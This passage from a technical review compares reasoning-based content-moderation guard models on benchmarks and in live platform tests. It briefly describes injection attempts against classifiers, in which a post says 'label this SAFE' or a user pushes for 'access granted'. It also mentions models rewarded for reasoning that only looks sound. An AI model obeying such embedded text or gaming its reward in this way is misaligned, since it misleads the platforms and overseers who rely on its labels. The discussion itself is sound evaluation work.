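| Images | 43.88% | 0% | 70.84% |
| Text with an image | 66.02% | 0% | 85.60% |
| Average, weighted by size | 56.53% | 41.77% | 79.07% |

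The two tests with images contain 6,577 of the 13,564 prompts, so a text-only model that scores zero on them loses almost half of its average. The older GuardReasoner is slightly better than its multimodal successor on text and on replies (81.22% against 79.42% for replies).

Some of the models that do accept images were also poorly matched to the tests. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed to check conversations about pictures, scored 0.48% on images alone. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *OMNIGUARD* that it classified every image in their tests as safe when no conversation came with it.

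The image test also favours GuardReasoner-VL, because Liu and colleagues pooled their five image collections, trained the model on 80% of the pictures and tested it on the remaining 20%. The test on text with images comes from SPA-VL, a dataset whose training portion they also used. Good scores on these tests show that the model learned the standards of those particular collections, which its competitors had to apply without the same training.

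### Was it the reasoning?

A fairer comparison is with a model trained on the same examples without the reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained one by supervised fine-tuning on the labels alone, and it scored lower than the model fine-tuned with reasoning. They again give the sizes of the differences only in charts. They did not then train the label-only model with GRPO, and in most of the image-classification experiments, comparing against such a model reversed the apparent benefit of reasoning.

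OmniGuard provides figures for a similar comparison. It is a guard model for text, images, video and audio, trained by distillation alone. Larger models received more than 210,000 inputs with their correct labels and wrote an explanation for each. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the labels and explanations together, and trained a second copy on the labels only. The average F1 scores were:

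| Input | Labels only | Labels and explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Images | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| Video | 79.8% | 81.4% |
| Audio | 63.7% | 65.8% |

Training on explanations improved results for every kind of input, by one to two points. Three tests combine text with a picture, a video or a recording. The model trained only on labels was less accurate than the untrained model on two of them, while the model trained on explanations was more accurate on all three. Zhu and colleagues report just accuracy for these tests, as they do for benchmarks that contain only unsafe items, so a model could score higher by flagging more items, whether or not they are unsafe.

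OmniGuard outputs the safety label first, then the categories of harm, then the explanation, although the paper describes its approach as slow thinking. As with the Think-After-Answer variant in image classification, the gain must then come from what the model learned from training to write explanations. An operator who wanted only the label could stop the model after a few tokens and avoid most of the computation.

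### GuardReasoner-Omni: video and audio

GuardReasoner-Omni extends the original recipe to video and audio with 181,000 examples, and it reverses two of the earlier design choices. Zhu and colleagues kept an example for reinforcement learning only if the fine-tuned model got it right in some attempts and wrong in others. This excludes the examples that GuardReasoner-VL had selected, those with no correct attempts, and should also remove many mislabelled ones.

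The new reward penalises length only when both labels are right:

$$R = F\,(R_{\text{acc}} - R_{\text{con}}), \qquad R_{\text{con}} = \beta \tanh\left(\frac{\max(0,\, L - L_{\text{target}})}{L_{\text{target}}}\right) \text{ if } R_{\text{acc}} = 1,$$

and otherwise R_con is 0. R_acc is the same half-and-half accuracy score as before, L is the number of tokens, and β is now the largest possible penalty. A correct response twice as long as the target loses 0.76β. A wrong response can be as long as it likes but gains nothing from its length.

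With this reward, the seven-billion-parameter model's average response shrank from 280 tokens to 177, and its F1 was practically the same as after GRPO without the length penalty. More than a third of the reasoning was evidently unnecessary for the label. The experiments do not include a label-only model, so whether the rest was necessary is untested.

On video prompts, GuardReasoner-Omni averaged 81.18%, compared with 68.96% for GuardReasoner-VL. The older model cannot take video, so Zhu and colleagues gave it 16 frames from each clip and flagged the clip if the model flagged any frame. This increases false alarms, since a model that wrongly flags 5% of harmless frames would flag 56% of harmless clips if its errors were independent. HolmesVAU, a two-billion-parameter model specialised for detecting unusual events in video, did as well as GuardReasoner-Omni on one test of violent footage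 (95.92% against 95.86%) and worse on two others.

On audio prompts, GuardReasoner-Omni averaged 86.00%, while the only other model tested, the general-purpose Qwen3-Omni, averaged 83.59%. Both did badly on MuTox, a collection of toxic speech, where GuardReasoner-Omni scored 45.43%.

GuardReasoner-Omni's largest lead over GuardReasoner-VL on a familiar kind of input was on images, where it scored 92.42% to 76.13%. Four of the five image benchmarks share their sources with GuardReasoner-Omni's training data, which includes two sources that GuardReasoner-VL did not train on in full. On text, the three-billion-parameter version scored 83.75%, just below the 84.33% of Qwen3Guard 4B, a text-only guard model, in its more lenient setting.

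### ProGuard: risks that are not on the list

A moderation policy can omit harms that nobody anticipated when writing it. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model to notice such gaps. During training, they shuffled the list of risk categories in the prompt and randomly deleted some. If the right category was missing, the model had to say that none fitted and propose a name for the risk.

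ProGuard learned this with GRPO alone, without a cold start, from 87,000 examples divided almost equally between text, images and combinations of the two. For an unsafe item, the reward has these parts:

- 1 point for the correct safety label on the request, and another for the reply if there is one.
- 0.5 points for judging correctly whether the right category is on the list.
- Up to 0.5 points for choosing that category or, if it is missing, for proposing a suitable name.

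A program scores a proposed name by measuring how similar its meaning is to a set of synonyms for the deleted category. If the closest match is 0.85, on a scale where 1 is identical, and the threshold is 0.7, the name gets (0.85 − 0.7) / 0.6, or 0.25 points. People who compared pairs of names agreed with the program's ranking more than 80% of the time.

Yu and colleagues then deleted half the categories from seven test sets. ProGuard-7B detected the missing categories with F1 scores between 57% and 68%. GPT-4o mini scored between 32% and 57%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash between 15% and 43%, because both tended to force a risk into one of the remaining categories. Proposing names for the missing categories was much harder. ProGuard-7B averaged between 6 and 33 out of 100 on each test set, and Gemini scored higher on two of the seven.

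These comparisons favour ProGuard, which was trained on the task with the same scoring rule, while the commercial models were given only a prompt. Three of the test sets also use the categories from ProGuard's training. A category deleted from one training prompt would still appear in others, so an "unfamiliar" category is often just one missing from the current prompt's list. The four test sets with outside categories are more convincing, though they cover much the same harms under different names.

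Yu and colleagues also trained a version of ProGuard that began with a cold start of supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of GPT-4o's reasoning. Neither this version nor the original was clearly better across five tasks, but the cold start raised the average length of the reasoning from 52 tokens to 114.

### The same model with different scores

Guard-model papers usually retest competing models, and their results do not always agree. Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 76.51% for GuardReasoner-VL-7B on ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, while Yu and colleagues report 95.32%. Most of ToxicChat is harmless, so the higher figure most likely also counts harmless prompts that the model recognised correctly. Comparing ProGuard's score from Yu and colleagues with GuardReasoner-VL's from Liu and colleagues would give ProGuard a lead of almost 20 points, but the two models are less than one point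 apart in Yu and colleagues' own table.

The most useful outside comparison is from August 2026. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, ran ten multimodal guard models through the same tests, and their scores for GuardReasoner-VL-7B can be set beside the original ones:

| Test | Liu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| HarmBench prompts (text) | 98.30% | 98.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation (text) | 70.98% | 70.9% |
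| SafeRLHF replies (text) | 66.37% | 66.6% |
| SPA-VL prompts (text with an image) | 85.60% | 83.1% |
| SPA-VL replies (text with an image) | 73.22% | 73.0% |
| HarmImageTest (images) | 70.84% | 62.4% |

The text results match almost exactly. The image result is more than eight points lower, and the three-billion-parameter model also scored more than six points lower on the same test. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. It may come from how they prepared the images or worded the prompt, but it makes the original image score look less reliable.

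ProGuard-7B and GuardReasoner-VL-7B also switched places on prompts from BeaverTails-V, which pairs text with images. Yu and colleagues reported 88.4% for ProGuard-7B and 80.5% for GuardReasoner-VL-7B, while Wang and colleagues reported 78.0% for ProGuard-7B and 87.5% for GuardReasoner-VL-7B.

Their own SafeAtlas Guard, which does not write out reasoning, has the best overall results in their table. It names one of five safety levels and a category of harm. A small additional layer estimates the probability of each level and converts the average level, μ, into a risk score of 100(μ − 1)/4. For example, if levels 3 and 4 each have a probability of 50%, the score is 62.5. An operator can then set a threshold on the score, as with a conventional classifier.

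| Guard model | Reasons first | Multimodal tests | Text tests | All tests |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Yes | 73.6% | 80.6% | 76.2% |
| ProGuard 7B | Yes | 74.1% | 79.8% | 76.2% |
| SafeAtlas Guard 2B | No | 79.1% | 83.0% | 80.5% |
| SafeAtlas Guard 8B | No | 79.7% | 83.7% | 81.2% |

SafeAtlas Guard, a model with two billion parameters and no written reasoning, thus beat two reasoning models more than three times its size, GuardReasoner-VL and ProGuard. Wang and colleagues, who ran the comparison, built SafeAtlas Guard but neither of the other two. SafeAtlas Guard had 1.5 million training examples and a newer base model, and Wang and colleagues tuned the threshold on validation data where a benchmark provided it.

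Three rival guard models, including GuardReasoner-VL, labelled the requests and replies used to train SafeAtlas Guard, and the five levels reflect how far those three agreed. Through these labels, SafeAtlas Guard may have picked up some of what GuardReasoner-VL learned from written reasoning. When Wang and colleagues compared their training choices, replacing yes/no labels with the five levels gave the largest improvement, much as more detailed labels had helped with hateful memes.

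## Kuaishou: moderating short videos and advertisements

Public benchmarks test guard models on widely shared categories of harm, but a platform has to enforce its own rules, which change. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with hundreds of millions of users, has published two moderation systems that write out their reasoning before giving a label. The earlier one, KuaiMod, checks ordinary videos, and there are published results from its live use. BLM-Guard checks advertisements. It uses GRPO, which KuaiMod does not, but has no published live results.

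### What BLM-Guard reads and learns from

In *BLM-Guard*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to moderate video advertisements lasting 5 to 45 seconds. Misleading advertisements often combine a truthful picture with an exaggerated voice-over, so the model receives both video frames and a transcript of the speech. Yang and colleagues left out automatically recognised on-screen text because overlays make it noisy, so the model has to read any subtitles from the frames.

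Each advertisement has a label for the scenario (one of seven, such as false marketing), the type of violation (such as exaggerated income) and the severity. Yang and colleagues produced the reasoning for the cold start as follows:

1. A program takes 16 evenly spaced frames and uses CLIP to compare each one with seven short descriptions of risks.
2. It divides the video into three equal parts, keeps the best-matching frame from each, and marks the most prominent region in each frame.
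3. InternVL3-78B, a much larger model, receives these frames, the transcript and the moderation rules. It describes the picture, summarises the speech and checks whether they agree. It then looks for violations and their causes before giving a verdict.

The choice of frames is a possible weak point. CLIP can recognise a weapon, but "false marketing" has no particular look.

The cold start minimises

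$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}(p_{\text{think}} \parallel p_{\text{rule}}).$$

The first term is the usual supervised loss on the label. The second term, weighted by λ, compares the words the model favours in its reasoning with keywords from the relevant rule. It steers the model towards the right rule, but a chain of thought can contain the right keywords and still be a bad argument.

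### Rewarding reasoning that follows the policy

For reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues kept the examples that the model had failed in all four attempts and joined some inputs to make harder ones, much as in GuardReasoner-VL. The reward is the sum of three parts:

- **Labels:** 1 if the scenario and the type of violation are both right, 0.5 if only the scenario is right, and 0 otherwise.
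- **Format:** 1 if the reasoning and the answer appear between the required markers, and 0 otherwise.
- **Critic:** a weighted score from another model, which reads the reasoning, the correct labels and the moderation guidelines. It chooses principles for the case, such as causal clarity, and scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1.

Suppose the critic gives causal clarity a weight of 0.6 and a score of 1, and the attribution of risk a weight of 0.4 and a score of 0.5. The critic's part of the reward is then 0.8. If the model named the right scenario but the wrong violation, its total is 0.5 + 1 + 0.8, or 2.3. A response with both labels right and worthless reasoning would get only 2.0. So the critic has far more influence here than the explanation terms had in Kmainasi and colleagues' work on hateful memes. Like ExPO-HM's entropy reward, it also gives GRPO a training signal when every response in a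 group has the same wrong label.

### BLM-Guard's results

Yang and colleagues used their own benchmark of Kuaishou advertisements to test the stages of training. For the consistency score, which runs from 0 to 1, they used GPT-4o to judge how well the reasoning follows moderation principles.

| Training of the 7B model | Scenario and type both right | F1 on violations | Consistency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
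| None | 70.1% | 68.0% | 0.64 |
| Supervised, answers only | 64.8% | 73.2% | 0.41 |
| Supervised, reasoning only | 61.2% | 69.9% | 0.59 |
| Supervised, 5,000 examples | 76.8% | 80.9% | 0.76 |
| Supervised, 13,000 examples | 79.3% | 86.7% | 0.76 |
| Supervised, 5,000 examples with rule keywords | 78.3% | 86.7% | 0.78 |
| With the label reward added | 80.1% | 89.4% | 0.78 |
| With the critic added | 91.4% | 96.9% | 0.85 |

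The rule keywords made 5,000 examples about as useful as 13,000. The label reward then added 1.8 points to strict accuracy, while the critic added 11.3. No experiment isolates the effect of the format reward.

The critic's contribution may not come entirely from better reasoning. The critic sees the correct labels, so its scores can also pass on information about them. The rise in consistency is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the consistency score measures nearly the same thing the critic rewards. Yang and colleagues did not train a direct-answer model with reinforcement learning, and their supervised answer-only model had lower strict accuracy than the untrained model, which suggests the baseline was weak.

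The eight outside baselines included two guard models, LlavaGuard and QwenGuard, and general models such as Kimi-VL-Thinking. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had an F1 of 80.1%. None had been trained on Kuaishou's labelled advertisements, so part of BLM-Guard's lead of almost 17 points comes from having learned the platform's rules. Yang and colleagues do not give the size of the test set. They also report good results on five public datasets, especially those about misinformation.

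The reported results are inconsistent, so it is hard to tell how often BLM-Guard flags acceptable advertisements. The main results table gives it a recall of 78.1% on non-risky advertisements, which is lower than five of the eight baselines, although the paper says BLM-Guard was best on every measure. That recall would mean a false positive rate of 22% and, with the reported precision of 97.6%, that about nine in ten test advertisements were violations. Yet the same table gives 98.6% accuracy on advertisements with no risk. It also has two columns for recall on risky advertisements that don't match. The untrained model scores 91.8% in one and 57.6% in the other. At least some of these figures or column labels must be wrong, and a platform would need the raw counts before relying on them.

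### KuaiMod: policy from past cases

*VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likens KuaiMod to common law, in which courts follow precedents, and ordinary moderation to a detailed legal code. Annotators decide whether a video is a violation and choose a category for it. If none fits, YuanQi-20B, Kuaishou's own multimodal model, proposes a new one, and people review it before adding it to the list. The list has grown from 15 kinds of violation to more than 100.

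To turn these cases into training examples, Lu and colleagues gave YuanQi-20B each video with its label and asked it to explain the decision. The model then rewrote the explanation as a fixed procedure:

1. Describe the frames.
2. Examine the description, title, speech and on-screen text for violations.
3. Check whether the category is already clear.
4. If it isn't, consider the users' comments.
5. Summarise the findings and give the label.

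People reviewed the results and corrected faulty reasoning. The smaller YuanQi-7B learned from these examples by supervised fine-tuning, then by direct preference optimisation on pairs of correct and incorrect responses. As with deliberative alignment, changing the policy requires more training.

Kuaishou makes such changes daily, using a few hundred examples. It provisionally labels popular and well-liked videos as acceptable and heavily reported or disliked ones as violations, then looks for cases where KuaiMod's verdict differs. Human reviewers decide which is correct. If they decide KuaiMod was right, the new training example explains what might have upset viewers and why the video still follows the rules. Without this review, a group of users could change the policy by reporting videos they disliked. Lu and colleagues call the process reinforcement learning from user feedback, but the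 training step is again direct preference optimisation.

### KuaiMod on its benchmark

The public benchmark has 1,000 Kuaishou videos, of which 422 are violations. These are the accuracies on the yes/no decision:

| Model | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4o | Prompt only | 76.2% |
| InternVL-7B | Yes/no labels | 82.3% |
| InternVL-7B | Detailed labels | 77.5% |
| InternVL-7B | KuaiMod's method | 89.8% |
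| YuanQi-7B | None | 52.7% |
| YuanQi-7B | KuaiMod without explanations of known labels | 86.7% |
| YuanQi-7B | KuaiMod without the fixed procedure | 86.6% |
| YuanQi-7B | KuaiMod without preference optimisation | 87.4% |
| YuanQi-7B | KuaiMod | 92.4% |

The InternVL rows give the fairest comparison because they share a base model. In those rows, KuaiMod's method beat training on yes/no labels by 7.5 points. That gain reflects the combined effect of written reasoning, help from a larger model and preference optimisation. Lu and colleagues did not apply preference optimisation to a label-only model.

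KuaiMod caught 84.6% of the violations and flagged only 1.9% of the acceptable videos, for a precision of 97%. If 1% of a platform's videos were violations, the same rates would give a precision of 31%. Real error rates would probably be worse, because the benchmark contains few borderline cases. Its acceptable videos had no user reports and a dislike rate below 0.1%, while the violations came from videos with many reports, dislikes or negative comments. Lu and colleagues also kept only videos on which the annotators agreed. In *UNIVID*, a paper from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that the benchmark covers only Chinese content and masks faces, unlike the videos a platform receives.

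### What the live tests showed

In live A/B tests, KuaiMod cut the rate of user reports by 24.3% on Kuaishou's Nebula app and by 19.0% in its Featured section. The number of daily users and total viewing time each changed by less than 0.02%. In a separate test on the main site, Kuaishou used KuaiMod's labels to personalise recommendations, and total viewing time rose by 0.063%.

The fall in reports does not show how much KuaiMod's classifications contributed. KuaiMod classified only videos with more than five reports, and Kuaishou stopped promoting the ones KuaiMod labeled as violations. Removing some of these videos at random would also have reduced reports, and Lu and colleagues do not report such a comparison. User reports are also an imperfect measure of harm, since a convincing scam may attract few of them.

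A well-run A/B test can show that a change caused a difference on a company's own platform, which no benchmark can do. But unless the company also tests a comparable direct classifier, the test cannot show that written reasoning caused the difference. Outsiders also cannot check the private labels or know which unsuccessful tests the company did not report.

KuaiMod's computing needs also limit its use. Kuaishou runs it on 48 RTX 4090 graphics cards, which together process 6.81 videos a second. That is about 588,000 videos a day at full load, slightly below the daily average of 600,000 candidate videos that Lu and colleagues report.

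### Critic rewards at Meta and Tencent

Meta's experiments also support using a critic, though their figures are more modest. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to three of the company's moderation tasks. When the reward depended on the final label, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand kept the reasoning orderly, but the model then justified the right label with plausible reasoning that misstated the policy.

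They therefore added a reward for reasoning of a suitable length and a score for whether the reasoning applied the policy correctly. On one task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's F1 was 0.47 with rewards for only the label and format. It rose to 0.54 with the length reward and to 0.60 when the policy score was added. The confidence intervals for the last two figures overlap widely (0.44 to 0.63 and 0.50 to 0.70). But a text model, Qwen3-8B, gained more from the policy score, rising from 0.49 to 0.61. A critic can still reward reasoning that merely looks good, a risk that also concerns OpenAI.

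Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. That matters when a policy changes and experts have to label new cases. On one task, training on 61 examples where the model's answers varied gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677 examples. BLM-Guard instead selected examples that the model always failed.

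Tencent's work on video advertisements shows that results depend on the task. *RAVEN* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, without a cold start, to name violations and locate them in time. Compared with supervised fine-tuning of the same model, precision rose from 80.5% to 82.6% and recall from 77.4% to 78.8%. The average overlap between predicted and annotated time intervals improved much more, from 0.46 to 0.56. Ji and colleagues also report better precision and recall in live tests.

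The successor system in *RAVEN++* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reached 87.8% precision and 82.8% recall. It rewards reasoning that resembles a larger model's, but it also adds knowledge about advertising, detailed labels and a new training schedule, so it is unknown how much the reasoning reward helped.

### Moving the judgment into a smaller model

Other deployed systems avoid writing reasoning for every video. At TikTok, Wang and colleagues put their one-token classifier behind a lightweight filter that removed 97.5% of the traffic. In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, automatic moderation actions rose by 41% and precision by 19%. The system used 1.5% as much computation as running the large model on everything.

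ByteDance's UNIVID uses a seven-billion-parameter model to describe each video and any possible violations, and a one-billion-parameter model to make the moderation decision directly. In simulations, the share of views that went to missed violations fell from 0.255% to 0.146%. Separately, after ByteDance launched a filter that uses UNIVID's internal vectors, the system caught 11.5% more violations and its precision rose from 35.9% to 75.6%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes on the platform could have contributed.

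Distillation can let a platform classify videos without running the large model in daily use. *MatchLM2Lite* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for TikTok that detects copied videos. The teacher is a multimodal model that compares two videos and returns a score without written reasoning. The small student learns to match the teacher's label probabilities and internal vectors, as well as the human labels. At 80% precision, distillation raised the student's recall from 57.2% to 66.9%, compared with 75.9% for the teacher. The student needs 0.86 trillion operations per comparison instead of the teacher's 25.4 trillion.

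In a two-week live test, the student reduced the view rate of copied videos by 2.5% without significantly changing how long users stayed. The system it replaced used only images, while the student also used sound and text, so the result combines the effects of distillation and the extra inputs.

*Deja Vu in Plots* (Qiao, Ao and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published example of distilling reasoned judgments, a system called CS-VAR that detects scams in live streams. It reads user actions, speech transcripts and on-screen text, but not images. A small model divides each stream into short segments of one person's behaviour and selects up to eight suspicious ones. For each, it retrieves a similar segment from another stream. A large language model, Doubao 1.5 Pro, considers these together and scores each segment's risk and importance, and the risk of the whole stream.

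The small model then trains on the loss

$$L = L_{\text{stream}} + \beta L_{\text{segment}} + \delta L_{\text{combined}}.$$

The first term compares the small model's prediction for the stream with the human label. The second compares its segment scores with the large model's. The third averages its segment scores, weighted by the importance the large model gave them, and compares the result with the large model's score for the stream. β and δ weight the last two terms. Only the small model runs in use, and it gives a score without writing any reasoning.

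On logs from two days in December 2025, CS-VAR caught 83.1% of risky streams at a 10% false positive rate, while the two models already in use caught 78.3% and 63.2%. But CS-VAR also has a different architecture, and the offline ablation suggests that distillation contributed little to the gain. Without distillation, recall at the same false positive rate fell only from 87.6% to 87.1%, and F1 from 71.0% to 69.3%.

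## gpt-oss-safeguard: classifying from a written policy

Kuaishou updates KuaiMod's policy by training the model on new examples every day. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads the policy in its prompt, so an operator can change a rule by editing a document. OpenAI released the model in October 2025 in two sizes, with weights that anyone can download, modify and use commercially. According to OpenAI, the larger version has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at a time, and fits on a single H100 graphics card. The smaller version has 21 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active at a time.

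### The policy as an input

gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy together with the item to classify, writes its reasoning, and then gives the label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary classifiers, which have to infer the rules from labelled examples. Deliberative alignment differs too, because it trains the policy into the model's weights.

*gpt-oss-safeguard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's software documentation, describes a simple setup in which the software places the policy in the system message and adds an instruction to end the reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". Suppose a video-game forum bans links to cheating software but allows discussion of it. A post explaining how a cheat avoids detection would pass. If the forum then adds a sentence banning such explanations, the new rule applies to the next post the model reads.

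OpenAI recommends this approach when harms change quickly, when a subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, or when a platform has too few examples to train one. Operators can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, depending on how long they can wait for a label.

Because the rules and the post are in the same prompt, a poster may try to instruct the classifier. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a related test, in which a user tries to get the model to write "access granted" against the system message's instructions. The larger model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, both worse than the gpt-oss models they came from. The test covered chat rather than classification, but a platform should check what happens when a post contains the words "label this SAFE".

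### Safety Reasoner and images

Both gpt-oss-safeguard models read only text. A platform could give them a meme's caption and a written description of the picture, but the description might omit a detail the model needs, as happened when DeepSeek-R1 had to work from a description of a bar chart.

OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The tool evaluates, step by step, the outputs of OpenAI's image generator and its video generator, Sora 2, and blocks unsafe ones in real time. OpenAI does not say whether Safety Reasoner receives the images and videos themselves or text about them, and it gives no accuracy figures for images.

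OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. This reward resembles the label reward that fell short on hateful memes, except that the model can draw on a written policy in its reasoning. OpenAI calls gpt-oss-safeguard an open implementation of the same approach, but has not published the exact reward, the algorithm or the number of training examples.

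### OpenAI's results

OpenAI tested the models on an internal dataset, on a moderation dataset it had published in 2022, and on ToxicChat:

| Model | Internal test, all policies right | 2022 dataset, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
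| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The internal scores look low because the test is strict. The model receives several policies at once, and an item counts as correct only if the model's label is right under every one of them. If a model is right with probability a on each of k policies, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole item right with probability

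$$a^k.$$

If errors were independent across policies, a model that is 95% accurate on each of ten policies would score about 60%. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used, but a score of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or 93% with ten. These figures are rough because real mistakes tend to cluster on difficult items.

The most informative comparison is with the original gpt-oss models, which also reason before answering. The gains of 14 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one therefore came from the additional training, not from reasoning itself. On the two public datasets, the same training added only 2.5 to 4.2 points. The larger gains may come partly from learning how OpenAI interprets its own policies. OpenAI did not train a version to answer directly, so its results do not show whether the reasoning was necessary.

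OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, though it doesn't say by how much. It suggests training such a classifier for more complex risks. A written policy is therefore most useful when no one has collected those labels yet, or when the rules are likely to change before anyone can.

### Policies with exceptions

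Real moderation policies have exceptions, and rules that apply only under certain conditions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, 2026) tests how well models handle these. It uses 1,000 text conversations between a user and a chatbot, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policies have about 16 independent rules. The next have about 29, including exceptions that can waive a rule and conditions that can make it stricter. The hardest have about 33 and express everything in invented concepts, so a model cannot rely on familiar ideas of what is unsafe.

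The model has to name exactly the rules that the conversation violates, usually five to seven of them. These are the shares of conversations for which it got the whole set right:

| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
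| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

gpt-oss-safeguard almost never found the right set once rules depended on each other. It did far better when Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the related exceptions and conditions with it. An operator could do the same, but would have to work out which rules belong together and run the model about 29 times per conversation instead of once.

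Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort. The extra reasoning made little difference when the policy's rules were independent, but it raised a score that allows for partial matches by 5.5 points when the rules had exceptions and conditions, and by 14.5 points when they used invented concepts. Because the model was the same each time, this is good evidence that reasoning before labeling can help when a policy takes several steps to apply. It also suggests that a short, simple policy may not need much reasoning.

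Even on independent rules, models often matched keywords instead of using the meaning of the conversation. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had quoted or denied as if the chatbot had endorsed it. Some apparent mistakes may be errors in the benchmark. Language models wrote the policies and voted on the correct labels, and human experts agreed with them on just over 90% of the cases they checked. The measure is so strict that one wrong label in the benchmark is enough to make a correct answer count as a failure.

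### Reading a policy and a picture

General multimodal models can also take a policy in the prompt. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gave several of them the policy of Bluesky, a social media platform, and tested them on 4,000 posts with text and often images. The policy is about 3,000 words long and consists of short definitions of the labels, the principles behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the detailed rules came from Hive, a company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels.

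With only the definitions, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and improved F1 by up to 25%. The rules slowed classification only a little. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, processed 49 posts a minute with the full policy and 61 with the definitions alone. Majumdar and colleagues also tried replacing the rules with past decisions, much as KuaiMod learns from precedents. For the best model, Gemini 3.5, ten typical posts for each label worked about as well as the rules (an F1 of 0.59 compared with 0.60), but they slowed Gemma 4 to about ten posts a minute.

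On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the models did as follows with the full policy:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 4, based on Llama 4 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Mistral | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Shieldstral, based on Mistral | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

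Gemini's F1 is nearly three times that of Bluesky's own system, but nearly half of Gemini's flags were wrong, while all of Bluesky's were correct. The random sample also contained few violations (only 2.7% of posts), so each one that a model catches or misses changes its recall by almost four percentage points. The researchers, who are not professional moderators, assigned the reference labels themselves.

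The two specialised guard models did worse than the general models they were built from. This is surprising for Shieldstral, whose main purpose is to support adaptable policies. *Shieldstral* reports its own tests of the model, which has three billion parameters and gives a one-word answer. The model's average F1 was 84.9% on text, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, and 83.8% on three image benchmarks, where the next-best model, OmniGuard, reached 77.6%. On a test of unfamiliar policies, it scored 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

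Shieldstral learned to tell policies apart from 54 million examples, many of which pair the same text with two similar questions. A text describing arson might be a "yes" for physical violence and a "no" for a neighbouring category. This approach needs a lot of training data but no reasoning at inference. On Bluesky, however, the model flagged 34% of the random posts. It was trained on short yes/no questions, which are very different from a 3,000-word policy. A higher threshold might also have removed some of the false alarms.

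Other systems from 2026 try to keep the policy flexible while generating less text. Nemotron-3.5-Safety, a four-billion-parameter model for text and images, can reason about custom categories and answer directly on its standard ones. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes a guard model for images that returns only a decision and the violated category. Its training labels come from explicit rules applied to attributes of each picture, so it is possible to see why a label changes when the policy does. *LPG* (2026) has a model work out what the user is really asking for, check only the relevant parts of the policy, and return a short verdict with the numbers of the violated items.

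A model that classifies from a written policy also needs a good policy, which is hard to write. OpenAI said that even experienced teams often struggle to turn general safety goals into precise rules, and that the results can leave gaps or block too much. Its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced six ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals.

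### A fast filter before the reasoning model

Computing cost is the other limit OpenAI acknowledges. The company says safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation in some of its recent launches. Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to run Gemini 3.5 on their 4,000 posts. At that rate, checking the 1.14 billion posts they collected from Bluesky between March and December 2025 would cost about $14 million.

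OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner reviews. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, 1% of which are violations. Its fast classifier sends 95% of the violations and 5% of the acceptable posts to the reasoning model, which then flags 90% of the violations and 2% of the acceptable posts it receives.

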